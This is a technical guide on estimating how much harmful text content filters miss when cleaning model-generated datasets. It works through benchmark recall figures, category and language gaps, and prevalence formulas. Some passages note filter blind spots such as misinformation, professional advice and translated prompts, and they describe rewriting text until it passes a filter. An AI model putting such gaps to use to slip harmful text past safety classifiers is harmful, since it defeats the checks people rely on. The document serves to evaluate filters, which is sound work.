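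In other respects the test was hard on the filters, because many of the failures were of kinds they were not built to detect. OpenAI's endpoint has no category for misinformation or for a chatbot's criticism of the company that deployed it, which RealHarm counts as a harm to that company. The 60 failures that the endpoint did not flag are therefore weak evidence of how often it misses hate or violence. GPT-4o's much better result suggests that a suitable category list helps, but GPT-4o was also given whole conversations and is far larger than a typical filter, so the list may not explain most of the difference.

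The sample is also small and comes from publicised cases. A reply that a built-in filter blocked would rarely have become a news story, so the sample will contain a larger share of what filters miss than ordinary use does. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark. All four work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in showing that filters are not enough, but they published the conversations, so others can check the results. For a team making a coverage table, the list of hazards is probably more useful than the detection rates, because it shows which hazards have caused trouble in practice.

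### Narrow lists and empty rows

A short category list is still a reasonable design, because people who label training data need definitions specific enough to agree on, and customers need to know what a flag means. A filter designed to catch every false statement would have no reliable way to identify most of them, and would presumably flag a lot of true text. The published definitions also make it possible to build a coverage table.

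The providers also don't present their lists as complete. OpenAI leaves the policy to developers, and Microsoft warns in its note that its service may be unable to judge content in context and recommends using it to support human judgement. However, the providers' wording does make it easier to mistake a list of categories for a definition of harm. Azure labels text that triggers none of its categories "safe", which Microsoft defines as "No harmful material detected".

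Once the table is finished, the team has to decide what to do about each empty row. Sometimes the provider has a separate detector, as Azure does for personal information. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* also describes a preview feature that lets customers define their own categories. Microsoft intends these to complement the standard categories, and recommends a clear definition and good examples of both harmful and harmless text. A custom category could work for dangerous diets, which a classifier can recognise from the wording. It won't work for eviction deadlines, because the examples would train the classifier to recognise legal advice, not to check whether it is correct.

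The hypothetical team needs someone who knows the law to check the deadlines in the answers. If it can't afford that, it can remove the legal answers from the dataset, or release them without claiming to have ruled out false legal advice.

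## Find out how much harmful text the filter misses

For the harms that a filter covers, the team still needs to know the filter's recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags. Measuring recall requires testing the filter on texts that someone has already judged.

Most well-known filters have published test results, but the results for a single filter can vary widely. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint on five public benchmarks of model responses. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was between 9.7% and 37.1% on four of them and 84.1% on the fifth. A team that relies on a filter therefore needs a test whose texts resemble its own in kind of harm, language, genre and length. It also matters whether the test used prompts or responses.

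### A recent test on model responses

*BELLS-O* is probably the best starting point for model-generated text, because it tests responses separately from prompts. It covers 33 systems and tests 23 of them on responses. The response test has 1,000 harmful prompt-response pairs, 100 in each of ten categories, and 300 harmless pairs. A language model wrote all the responses. The five best systems detected between 94.3% and 96.1% of the harmful responses, and none of the differences among them was statistically significant. The top five on the matching test of prompts detected between 92.9% and 94.9% of the harmful prompts.

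OpenAI's endpoint flagged 69.9% of the harmful responses (95% interval 67.0% to 72.7%) and 0.7% of the harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma-2B flagged the fewest harmful responses, 18.0%. If a paper mentions only "a moderation filter", that filter could therefore miss 4% of clearly harmful responses or 82%.

How much a filter misses also depends on its settings. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one of the top five, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. It detected 95.8% of the harmful responses when the researchers counted "controversial" as harmful, but would have detected 88.8% if they had counted only "unsafe". The lower figure is the relevant one for a team that deletes only texts labeled "unsafe".

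These figures can also go out of date. The researchers compared their results with a run from about six months earlier, made under somewhat different conditions. The figure for OpenAI's endpoint had fallen by one point on responses. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, had gained 7.8 points, most likely because its vendor had updated it.

### Recall depends on the kind of harm

The table shows the share of harmful responses that OpenAI's endpoint flagged in each category, with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in its stricter setting for comparison.

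| Category of harmful response | OpenAI's endpoint | 95% interval | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 93% | 86–97% | 99% |
| Self-harm | 84% | 76–90% | 91% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 84% | 76–90% | 100% |
| Harm to minors | 79% | 70–86% | 100% |
| Other illegal activities | 76% | 67–83% | 98% |
| Cyber offences | 75% | 66–82% | 99% |
| Privacy | 72% | 63–80% | 99% |
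| Sexual content | 64% | 54–73% | 98% |
| Cheating, plagiarism, credential fraud and spam | 40% | 31–50% | 84% |
| Scams, manipulation and misinformation | 32% | 24–42% | 90% |

The overall figure of 69.9% gives each category the same weight, which is unlikely to match a real dataset. To adjust it, the team can multiply each category's recall by that category's share of its harmful texts and add up the results. Suppose that half of the invented team's harmful texts involve scams or misinformation, 30% involve self-harm and 20% involve privacy. Then its expected recall is

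0.5 × 32% + 0.3 × 84% + 0.2 × 72% = 55.6%

If 60% of the harmful texts involved physical harm and 40% self-harm, the same table would give 89.4%. The team won't know its mix in advance and can't infer it reliably from the flagged texts, which over-represent the categories the filter catches well. Weights guessed from the prompts are still better than equal weights.

Some of the low figures, such as the endpoint's on RealHarm, are partly due to gaps in OpenAI's category list, which omits misinformation and plagiarism. Differences in definition also contribute. One published example of harmful sexual content is advice on wearing a mask or wig to avoid being recognized at an orgy, which a filter looking for sexual descriptions could reasonably pass.

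Azure's text classifier flagged 52.9% of harmful prompts and came 23rd of 24 systems, in a single run that the researchers treat as only indicative. It caught 7% of the prompts about cyber offences and 13% of those about privacy, neither of which is among its four categories. But it caught 93% of the sexual content, 90% of the self-harm and 90% of the hate speech, the last being the second-highest figure in the test. A team concerned only with those three harms would greatly underestimate how much the filter catches if it relied on the overall figure.

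### Prompts, responses and who wrote them

A filter's recall on prompts can be a poor guide to its recall on responses. In *BELLS-O*, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 46.2% of harmful prompts about privacy but 72% of the responses. For cyber offences, it flagged 90% of prompts but 75% of responses, possibly because the purpose is clear from a request to hack someone's camera, while the answer may read like ordinary technical documentation. Some general language models used as filters had even larger gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, flagged 64.6% of harmful prompts and 92.1% of harmful responses.

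How much harmful text a filter misses also depends on where the text came from. In the test of prompts, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 62.0% of the harmful prompts that the researchers wrote by hand, 76.8% of those from existing datasets and 80.6% of those that a language model generated. Part of the gap between the handwritten and generated prompts comes from the mix of categories. The generated prompts include 70 about harm to minors, a category that the endpoint detects well and for which the researchers wrote no prompts. If it flagged 95% of those 70, its average for the category, then it flagged about 77% of the other generated prompts, which is still about 15 points above the rate for handwritten ones.

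The response test contains only generated text, so the same comparison isn't possible there. If the gap is similar for responses, 69.9% is too high for text that people wrote. The invented team's texts came from a model, so the test matches them better, but still not closely. The researchers used a model without safety training and told it to play an "evil LLM" that puts harm before relevance. A second model then paraphrased the responses, which removed some of the remaining hedges. The resulting text is quite different from an ordinary chatbot's answer that recommends a dangerous dose but is otherwise careful.

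A filter may also have an advantage on text from a related model. In an early run, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and beat the other systems by a wide margin. The researchers became suspicious because the generated prompts came from a modified Mistral model. After they had these prompts paraphrased, Ministral's overall detection fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. So a detection rate measured on one model's text may not hold for another's, especially when the filter and the model that wrote the text belong to the same family.

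### Why clear-cut test items probably overstate recall

*BELLS-O* uses only items designed to be clearly harmful or clearly harmless. This makes the labels easier to defend, but the filters probably perform better on these items than they would on a real dataset. Clearly harmful text tends to score far above a filter's threshold, so the filter still flags it even if the score is somewhat inaccurate. The same inaccuracy can turn a flag into a pass when the text is borderline, because its score is closer to the threshold.

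Qwen3Guard's two settings provide some evidence for this. The difference between 95.8% and 88.8% means that the guard rated 7% of the harmful responses as only controversial, even though the researchers meant all of them to be unambiguous. With subtler texts, the guard would presumably rate a larger share as controversial and a larger share as safe.

Other test sets leave out ambiguous texts too. Choi and colleagues had three language models label the specialised texts, then discarded the 4.8% on which no two models chose the same category. Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial filters on four datasets, and in two of these their overall comparison included only texts on which all annotators agreed. This is sensible when comparing filters, but it removes the texts on which they are most likely to fail.

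One weakness of the response test could make a filter's published recall too low rather than too high. An author checked 200 of the 1,000 responses labeled harmful, but nobody systematically checked the other 800. If some of those were actually harmless, the test counted a miss each time the filter correctly passed one.

A team that counts only blatant harm as harmful can use the published figures with little adjustment. If its definition also includes milder or more ambiguous text, the team should expect lower recall, although *BELLS-O* doesn't show how much lower. None of these figures apply to text written to get past a filter.

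### Hate speech without slurs

The response test leaves out hate speech because the generated replies to hateful statements mostly agreed with them without adding anything harmful. The nearest current figure for OpenAI's endpoint comes from hateful prompts, of which it detected 76% (interval 67% to 83%). These prompts are mostly statements rather than requests, so they resemble posts that a model might write.

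In *Lost in Moderation*, an older but more detailed study, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services between March and August 2024. OpenAI has since replaced the model it offered then, Microsoft has replaced Azure Content Moderator with Azure AI Content Safety, and Perspective API is about to close. The miss rates are therefore out of date, but they show a weakness that newer filters may share.

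The researchers compared explicit hate speech with implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or threats and often without naming it. One example is the claim that the amount of melanin in people's skin determines their worth. The table shows the share of hateful texts that each service missed in two datasets with explicit hate speech, Civil Comments and HateXplain, and in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on implicit hate and stereotypes. The last column shows the share of harmless SBIC texts that each service flagged.

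| Service in 2024 | Missed, Civil Comments | Missed, HateXplain | Missed, SBIC | Harmless texts flagged, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 25.6% | 8.9% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 20.6% | 55.0% | 21.8% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 10.3% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 4.0% | 22.4% | 50.3% |

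Every service missed a larger share of the harmful texts in SBIC than in either explicit dataset, and OpenAI's missed more than half. Amazon's miss rate was only slightly higher in SBIC than in HateXplain. Google's service missed the least, but it flagged half of the harmless texts in SBIC and 77% of those in HateXplain. A filter that flags everything misses nothing, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

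The threshold caused some of the misses. On SBIC, OpenAI's endpoint had an AUC of 81.1%, which means that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 81% of the time. But its decisions to flag or not flag were correct for only 67.4% of the texts. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate speech, but it would also have flagged more than 9% of the harmless texts.

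The effect of length is less clear. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the longer texts in Civil Comments, which average 48 words, were easier for the services. Yet OpenAI's and Microsoft's services missed a larger share of hateful texts there than in HateXplain, where the texts are shorter. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of length. OpenAI advised submitting about 2,000 characters at a time for the best results. The texts in *BELLS-O* are also poorly suited to the question, because the prompts are mostly short, direct requests and the researchers did not test long documents. A team that filters 3,000-word stories has little published evidence about how much harmful text its filter will miss.

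### Over-flagging changes what the dataset contains

The same audit found that the services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They flagged too many harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and counter-speech, which challenges hateful claims and may repeat them to do so. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

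If a team deletes whatever the filter flags, the harmless texts it loses can be concentrated in a few subjects. In the invented example, the filter flags 1,980 of 99,000 harmless texts, or 2%. Suppose that 3,000 of the 99,000 mention a minority group and that the filter flags 20% of those. The team then deletes 600 of the 3,000, but only 1,380 of the other 96,000, or 1.4%. The overall false positive rate is still 2%, so you can't tell from it that the dataset has lost a fifth of its harmless texts that mention a minority group.

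Implicit hate speech about the same groups may well get past the filter, because it often contains none of the words that set it off. The filter would then keep a polite claim that some people are worth less than others but remove a text that quotes a slur to condemn it. A model trained on the remaining texts would be trained on fewer ordinary mentions of these groups.

The team can check for this problem before deleting anything. It can search the dataset for the names of groups and compare the flag rate for texts that mention each group with the overall rate of 2.78%. A much higher rate doesn't prove that the filter is wrong, since texts about a group may contain more real hate speech. Someone has to read the flagged texts to find the harmless ones and keep them, which is manageable because the whole invented dataset has only 2,780 flagged texts.

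### Finance, medicine and law

The invented team's texts include answers about health, money and the law, where a harmful passage can look like ordinary professional language. Choi and colleagues built a test for these three fields, with 2,275 English prompts, 1,188 of them paired with a response. They took technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them. One request is for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding it can mislead investors. A filter that doesn't recognise the term has little basis for flagging the request.

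On the responses, OpenAI's endpoint had an F1 score of 0.6% and Azure's classifier 2.6%. Two guard models did far better, with WildGuard at 77.4% and Llama Guard 3 at 84.2%. The researchers' own guard, also called ExpGuard, reached 92.7%. WildGuard was much weaker in medicine (62.8%) than in finance or law (both above 82%).

F1 is not recall, but these two scores are low enough to show how little the commercial filters caught. If c is the number of correct flags, f the number of false flags and m the number of misses, then

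F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m)

The test has 1,188 responses, so c + f + m can't exceed 1,188. OpenAI's endpoint has an F1 score that rounds to 0.6%, so it correctly flagged at most 3 responses. By the same reasoning, Azure correctly flagged at most 15.

The comparison is imperfect because neither filter has a category for bad professional advice and some of the labels are debatable. One of the dataset's published examples is a reply to someone who wants to exploit loopholes to avoid prosecution. The reply recommends a criminal defence lawyer and warns that exploiting loopholes is unethical, so passing it seems defensible, but the dataset labels it "unsafe".

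Language models assigned the labels, and people with banking experience checked only the finance part. Their labels matched the models' almost completely, but they could see the models' labels while choosing their own, which may have raised the agreement. The researchers trained their guard model on data made the same way as the test data, so its miss rate of 10.5% may not hold elsewhere. Even so, debatable labels can hardly explain why OpenAI's endpoint made only 3 correct flags. A pass from that endpoint is almost no evidence against this specialised kind of harm, and a team that needs such evidence would do better with a guard model.

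### Other languages

Microsoft says it trained and tested the harm categories of its Azure filter in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The filter also accepts text in other languages, but Microsoft warns that its quality may vary.

Most of the evidence on recall comes from English. Hartmann and colleagues note that earlier studies often found worse performance in languages such as Hindi and Arabic than in English. *BELLS-O* allows a more recent comparison. It used a language model to translate harmful prompts into languages with relatively little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, to study translation as a way around safeguards. The 547 translated prompts also show how detection changes with language.

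| System | Harmful English prompts flagged | Harmful translated prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 83.2% |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 41.1% |

The comparison is rough because the English figures include hate speech and prompts from existing datasets, which the researchers did not translate, and because a poor translation can obscure the harm. All the systems in the table except Lakera Guard are general language models that the researchers asked for a verdict. The researchers did not run OpenAI's endpoint or Azure's classifier on the translations. Still, the drop ranges from almost nothing to 24 points, so an English figure is a poor guide to performance in another language, even for systems that do equally well in English.

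False positives can also rise when prompts are translated. Ministral 3B flagged 1.7% of the harmless English prompts and 20.2% of the harmless translated ones. A filter may therefore flag more text in one language because it is less accurate in that language, even if the text is no more harmful.

A dataset in several languages needs a separate recall figure for each language. As a quick check, the team can translate a few hundred texts into English and run the filter on both versions. If the filter often flags the translation but passes the original, it is probably missing harmful text in the original language. The reverse pattern suggests false positives, although translation errors could produce either pattern.

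### When no published figure fits

No published test closely matches the example team's short answers about health, money and the law. The team can run a small test itself by collecting harmful texts in the same format and counting how many the filter misses. It can create these texts by editing harmless answers from the dataset to make them harmful, for example by changing a safe dose to a dangerous one. This keeps the length, language and style the same, and the team can include borderline cases.

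Test texts drawn from the filter's own flags can't show what it misses, because the filter would catch all of them again and its recall would appear to be 100%. A public dataset can have the same flaw in a milder form. When Choi and colleagues gathered real conversations to train their guard, they used labels from OpenAI's endpoint to select harmful and harmless prompts. That was a reasonable way to balance a training set, but a test set built the same way would contain too few of the harmful texts that the endpoint misses.

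A small test gives an imprecise answer. The intervals in *BELLS-O* come from a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson. If the filter flags a share p of n harmful texts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the filter flags 40 of 50 harmful texts, its measured recall is 80%, with an interval from 67% to 89%. If it flags 160 of 200, the measured recall is the same, but the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. The interval accounts for chance in the selection of texts, but not for differences between the test texts and the harmful texts in the dataset. For instance, if the team's editors write only obvious examples, they will repeat the problem of clear-cut test items.

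The invented example has so far assumed a recall of 80%. The team's own test might confirm that figure, but the weighted figures for OpenAI's endpoint suggest 56%. Using both as a range when calculating how much harmful text remains is better than choosing the higher one.

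## Calculate how much harmful text remains after filtering

How much harmful text remains after filtering depends on the prevalence p (the share of texts that are harmful before filtering), the recall r and the false positive rate f. In the invented example, p is 1% and f is 2%. Suppose first that recall is 60%, closer to the 56% that the published figures suggest than to the 80% assumed so far.

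### The residual rate

A harmful text passes with probability 1 − r, so harmful texts that pass make up p(1 − r) of the dataset. A harmless text passes with probability 1 − f, so harmless texts that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The residual rate is the share of harmful texts among all those that pass:

residual rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The filter flags 600 of the 1,000 harmful texts in the example and passes the other 400. It also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless texts and passes the other 97,020. In total, it flags 2,580 texts and passes 97,420, of which 400, or 0.41%, are harmful.

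Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for medical tests. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for the negative predictive value, which is the share of people with a negative result who don't have the disease. The residual rate is one minus that value.

When harm is rare, the false positive rate has little effect on the residual rate. If the filter flagged 20% of the harmless texts instead of 2%, the residual rate would rise only to 0.50%. This rise would come from deleting 19,800 harmless texts, while the same 400 harmful ones remained. The estimated number of harmful texts is therefore worth reporting along with the rate.

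### Why "99.6% clean" is weak evidence

The team could describe its filtered dataset as 99.6% clean, but it was 99% clean before filtering and would have stayed so if the filter had flagged 2% of texts at random. The table shows how the same filter, with 60% recall and a 2% false positive rate, affects datasets with other prevalences of harmful text.

| Harmful before filtering | Clean before filtering | Clean after filtering |
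|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 95.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 90.7% |

The filter catches 60% of the harmful texts in every row, so most of the variation in the last column comes from differences between the datasets. Readers learn more when told that filtering cut the harmful share from 1% to 0.41% and left about 400 harmful texts.

Real filters can also produce percentages that make them look more effective than they are. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a language model's responses to 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. Human annotators judged 46 of the responses harmful. Azure's filter flagged 120 responses, including 16 of the harmful ones, so 30 harmful responses remained among the 1,130 that passed. Filtering raised the share of harmless responses only from 96.3% to 97.3%. The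 filter's recall was 35%, with a 95% interval from 23% to 49%.

The researchers also tested a different filter on responses to 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot. Filtering raised the share of harmless responses from 98.7% to 99.4%, although the filter missed 35 of the 75 harmful ones. Language models labeled the responses for harm in this test, so its counts are less certain.

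### Estimating prevalence from the flags

The residual formula requires the prevalence, which the team doesn't know. It does know the share of texts that the filter flagged, q. Some of those flags are correct and some are false:

q = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen (1978) derived for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. They first showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

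The hypothetical team's filter flagged 2,780 texts, so q is 2.78%. If f is 2%, the formula gives the following results for each recall figure.

| Recall | Estimated prevalence | Harmful texts that passed | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00% | 200 | 0.21% |
| 60% | 1.34% | 538 | 0.55% |
| 56% | 1.44% | 636 | 0.65% |

At 60% recall, the residual rate is 0.55%. It would be 0.41% if prevalence were 1%, but that prevalence would have produced only 2,580 flags, fewer than the filter raised. Lower recall increases the estimate because the filter misses a larger share of the harmful texts and because the same number of flags implies that there were more harmful texts to begin with. Reducing recall from 80% to 56% therefore triples the residual rate.

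### When the error rates come from other data

The Rogan-Gladen formula is exact if r and f are correct for the texts in question, but teams often take these rates from a published test. In *BELLS-O*, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 69.9% of harmful responses and 0.7% of harmless ones. With those figures, the team in the invented example would estimate a prevalence of 3.0% and conclude that about 900 harmful texts had passed the filter, although the example contains only 1,000 harmful texts in total.

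Most of the error comes from the false positive rate. *BELLS-O* measured this rate on only 300 harmless responses, of which the filter presumably flagged two. The 95% interval for two in 300 is about 0.2% to 2.4%, which includes the example's true rate of 2%. With recall held at 69.9%, the estimated prevalence falls from 3.7% to 0.6% as the false positive rate rises across that interval.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) in East Africa. The researchers took the test's error rates from an earlier study, in which it gave one false positive among 32 women without HIV. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that one false positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

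False positives matter most when harm is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model as a classifier to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. They measure r and f on a random sample drawn in the same way as the content they are studying, because the classifier may make more errors on some kinds of content than others.

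The invented team could also measure f on its own texts, but this takes a lot of reading. If it checked 1,000 randomly chosen harmless texts and the filter had flagged 20 of them, uncertainty about f alone would give a 95% interval for prevalence from below zero to 2.1%. With 10,000 harmless texts, the interval would narrow to between 0.65% and 1.35%. But by then the team would also have found about 100 harmful texts, and counting them would give a more precise estimate of prevalence.

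A cheaper approach is to read the flagged texts. At a minute each, the 2,780 texts would take 46 hours. In the example, the reader would find 800 harmful ones, and the team could then estimate the number that passed without knowing f:

harmful texts that passed = 800 × (1 − r) / r

This gives 200 at 80% recall and 629 at 56%. Recall still has to come from a separate test.

Recall may also differ between datasets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to a language model's judgments of whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. It took the model's error rates from 164 pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers, and applied them to 65,704 pairs that included such comparisons. It calls the assumption that the rates carry over "plausible but untested". The assumption is harder to accept for a moderation filter, because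 the recall of OpenAI's endpoint in *BELLS-O* ranged from 32% to 93% depending on the kind of harm.

Low recall also makes the formula more sensitive to errors in f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small. In the invented example, an error of 0.1 percentage points in f shifts the estimated prevalence by about 0.13 points at 80% recall and about 0.33 points at 32% recall.

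The formula can give a negative prevalence, which is a common problem according to Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. If the invented team assumed a false positive rate of 3%, it would expect about 3,000 flags from harmless texts alone, more than the 2,780 it observed. The estimated prevalence would be −0.3%. The assumed 3% is almost certainly too high for this dataset, because chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large in 100,000 texts. Rounding the estimate up to zero and reporting that the dataset contained no harmful texts would therefore be a mistake.

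### When the filter flags nothing

Suppose another team runs 10,000 texts through a filter and the filter flags none. The Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't help here, because it gives zero or a negative number when q = 0. But the team can still calculate an upper bound on the flag rate.

If the filter flags a share q of texts from this source, the probability of no flags in n texts is (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals 5% when q is approximately 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of 10,000 texts is flagged, the 95% upper bound on the flag rate is about 0.03%.

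To turn this into a bound on the prevalence of harmful text, p, the team needs the filter's recall, r, which is the fraction of harmful texts it flags. Correctly flagged texts make up rp of all texts, so p can't exceed 0.03% divided by r. At 40% recall, the bound is 0.075%, or seven or eight harmful texts per 10,000 from the same source. At 4% recall, it is 0.75%. If the recall is unknown, it might be zero for the harm in question, in which case the absence of flags puts no limit on p.

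The bound for these particular 10,000 texts is slightly lower. If six of them were harmful and the filter had a 40% chance of catching each one independently, it would miss all six with probability 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The team could therefore say with 95% confidence that the batch contains at most five harmful texts. But misses are often not independent. If all the harmful texts gave false legal advice and the filter had no category for that, the batch could contain hundreds of them and the filter would flag none.

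Vets face a similar problem when they try to show that a region's cattle are free from an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the statistical methods for this, explain that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. In practice, vets choose a low prevalence to rule out and calculate how likely their tests would have been to detect an infection at that level. If 0.1% of the 10,000 texts were harmful, a filter with 40% recall would have flagged at least one with 98% probability. If only 0.01% were harmful, that probability would be 33%, so the absence of flags can rule out a prevalence of 0.1% but not 0.01%.

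If the filter flags nothing, that is also a reason to check it. With a false positive rate of 2%, it should have flagged about 200 of 10,000 harmless texts. Either its false positive rate on these texts is far below 2%, or something is wrong with the filter or the script that records its results.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality check that missed defects because it was badly designed. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, but human review of the same conversations found 23 distinct defects. A language model scored each conversation, but the check did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model noted a suspected bug in 125, and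 the check again flagged none. The study tested service quality, not harm, but a moderation script that did not use its filter's scores would also report no harmful text, even if the filter had detected some.

### Discarding or regenerating flagged texts

The residual formula assumes that the team deletes flagged texts. Many teams instead regenerate each flagged text until one passes, so that every prompt has a response. This can leave much more harmful text in the dataset than deletion would.

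Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are risky and yield harmful text 90% of the time, while the other 950 never do. The filter has 80% recall and no false positives. On the first attempt, the model writes 45 harmful texts, and the filter flags 36 of them. If the team discards those 36, it keeps 964 texts, of which 9 are harmful.

If the team instead regenerates flagged text, each attempt at a risky prompt has a 72% chance of being flagged, an 18% chance of producing harmful text that passes and a 10% chance of producing harmless text that passes. The team retries until a text passes, and that text has an 18/28, or 64%, chance of being harmful. The residual formula gives the same result with a prevalence of 90%. Across the 50 risky prompts, about 32 harmful texts enter a dataset of 1,000, compared with 45 without a filter.

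Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version of this result for systems that generate answers until an imperfect automatic check accepts one. However many times the system attempts a task, its chance of ending with a correct answer can't exceed the share of correct answers among those the check accepts for that task. By Iyengar's formula for a limited number of attempts, the chance that a risky prompt in the invented example ends with harmful text after at most N attempts is 64% × (1 − 0.72ᴺ).

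| Attempts allowed per prompt | Texts kept | Harmful texts kept | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discarding) | 964 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 974 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 990 | 26 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 998 | 31 | 3.1% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |

The rate rises because harmless prompts need only one attempt, while risky prompts get repeated chances to produce harmful text that the filter misses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in programming tasks. The researchers had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then used more thorough tests to find the programs that were still wrong. Models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed the standard tests was more likely to be wrong. When the researchers counted a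 wrong program as four times as bad as a correct one was good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

Regenerating leaves more harmful text than discarding here only because the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. If all 1,000 prompts had the same 4.5% chance of yielding harmful text, regenerating would leave about 9 harmful texts, as discarding does. The figure of 32 also assumes that the filter has 80% recall on every risky prompt. If it caught all the harmful text from 40 of them and none from the other 10, regenerating would again leave 9, because the filter would reject every harmful replacement for the 40. Real filters probably fall somewhere between these cases.

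Discarding also removes most of the dataset's texts on the subjects of the risky prompts. If the team needs those subjects, it can regenerate instead and have someone read the replacements. In the example, that person would read only 36 texts, which include about 23 of the 32 harmful ones. The team can easily find the replacements if its log records the number of attempts for each prompt.

### Text optimised to pass the filter

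Some teams have a model rewrite flagged text instead of starting again. Hu and colleagues tested this and ran each rewrite through the same filter. They point out that the second check guarantees "consistency with the deployed filter, not ground-truth safety".

They also used an automatic method to improve the rewriting model's instructions, which tried different instructions and scored the resulting rewrites. In the test with public data, most of the score came from passing the filter, which contributed 0.6. Relevance to the user's prompt added up to 0.3, and a separate rating of harmlessness added up to 0.1. A relevant, harmless rewrite that the filter flagged could score 0.4, while a relevant one that passed could score 0.9 with no credit for harmlessness. The researchers subtracted heavy penalties for rewrites that were reliably harmful, which should have prevented the worst results.

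Selecting or rewriting texts until they pass the filter can make its measured recall invalid. A recall of 80% means that the filter catches 80% of harmful texts that nobody selected or edited to avoid it. A rewritten text can pass because the harm is gone or because only the words that triggered the filter are gone, and the team can't tell which from the filter's result.

The rewrites in this study seem to have been safe. Of the 120 responses that Azure's filter had flagged, 117 passed after rewriting, and human annotators judged all 117 safe and relevant. By the rule for zero events, this puts the harmful share of such rewrites below about 2.6%. The evidence for their safety comes from the annotators, because the 117 were selected for passing the filter. The researchers also found that some rewrites on topics close to self-harm had lost the original response's crisis-line information, which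 a filter for harmful wording is not designed to detect.

Rewriting did not affect the 30 harmful responses that the filter had missed. The residual rate still fell from 2.65% to 2.41%, because the 117 rewrites increased the number of harmless responses.

A team that edits its generation prompt until the filter flags fewer texts is also optimising against the filter, even if it doesn't intend to. Suppose the invented team changes its prompt and flags fall from 2,780 to 2,100. If recall is still 80% and the false positive rate is still 2%, the prevalence has fallen to about 0.13%, and only about 26 harmful texts pass. But 2,100 flags would also result if the prevalence were still 1% and the new prompt had reduced recall to 12%, in which case 880 harmful texts pass. To tell these cases apart, the team needs harm judgements from people, or from a classifier that wasn't used to choose the prompt.

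## Add a second filter or a language model as judge

A second automatic check can catch harmful texts that the first missed. Suppose the team in the invented example runs filter A, with 60% recall, and then filter B, with 55% recall, on the same texts. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 harmful texts.

| Harmful texts, invented example | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 450 | 150 | 600 |
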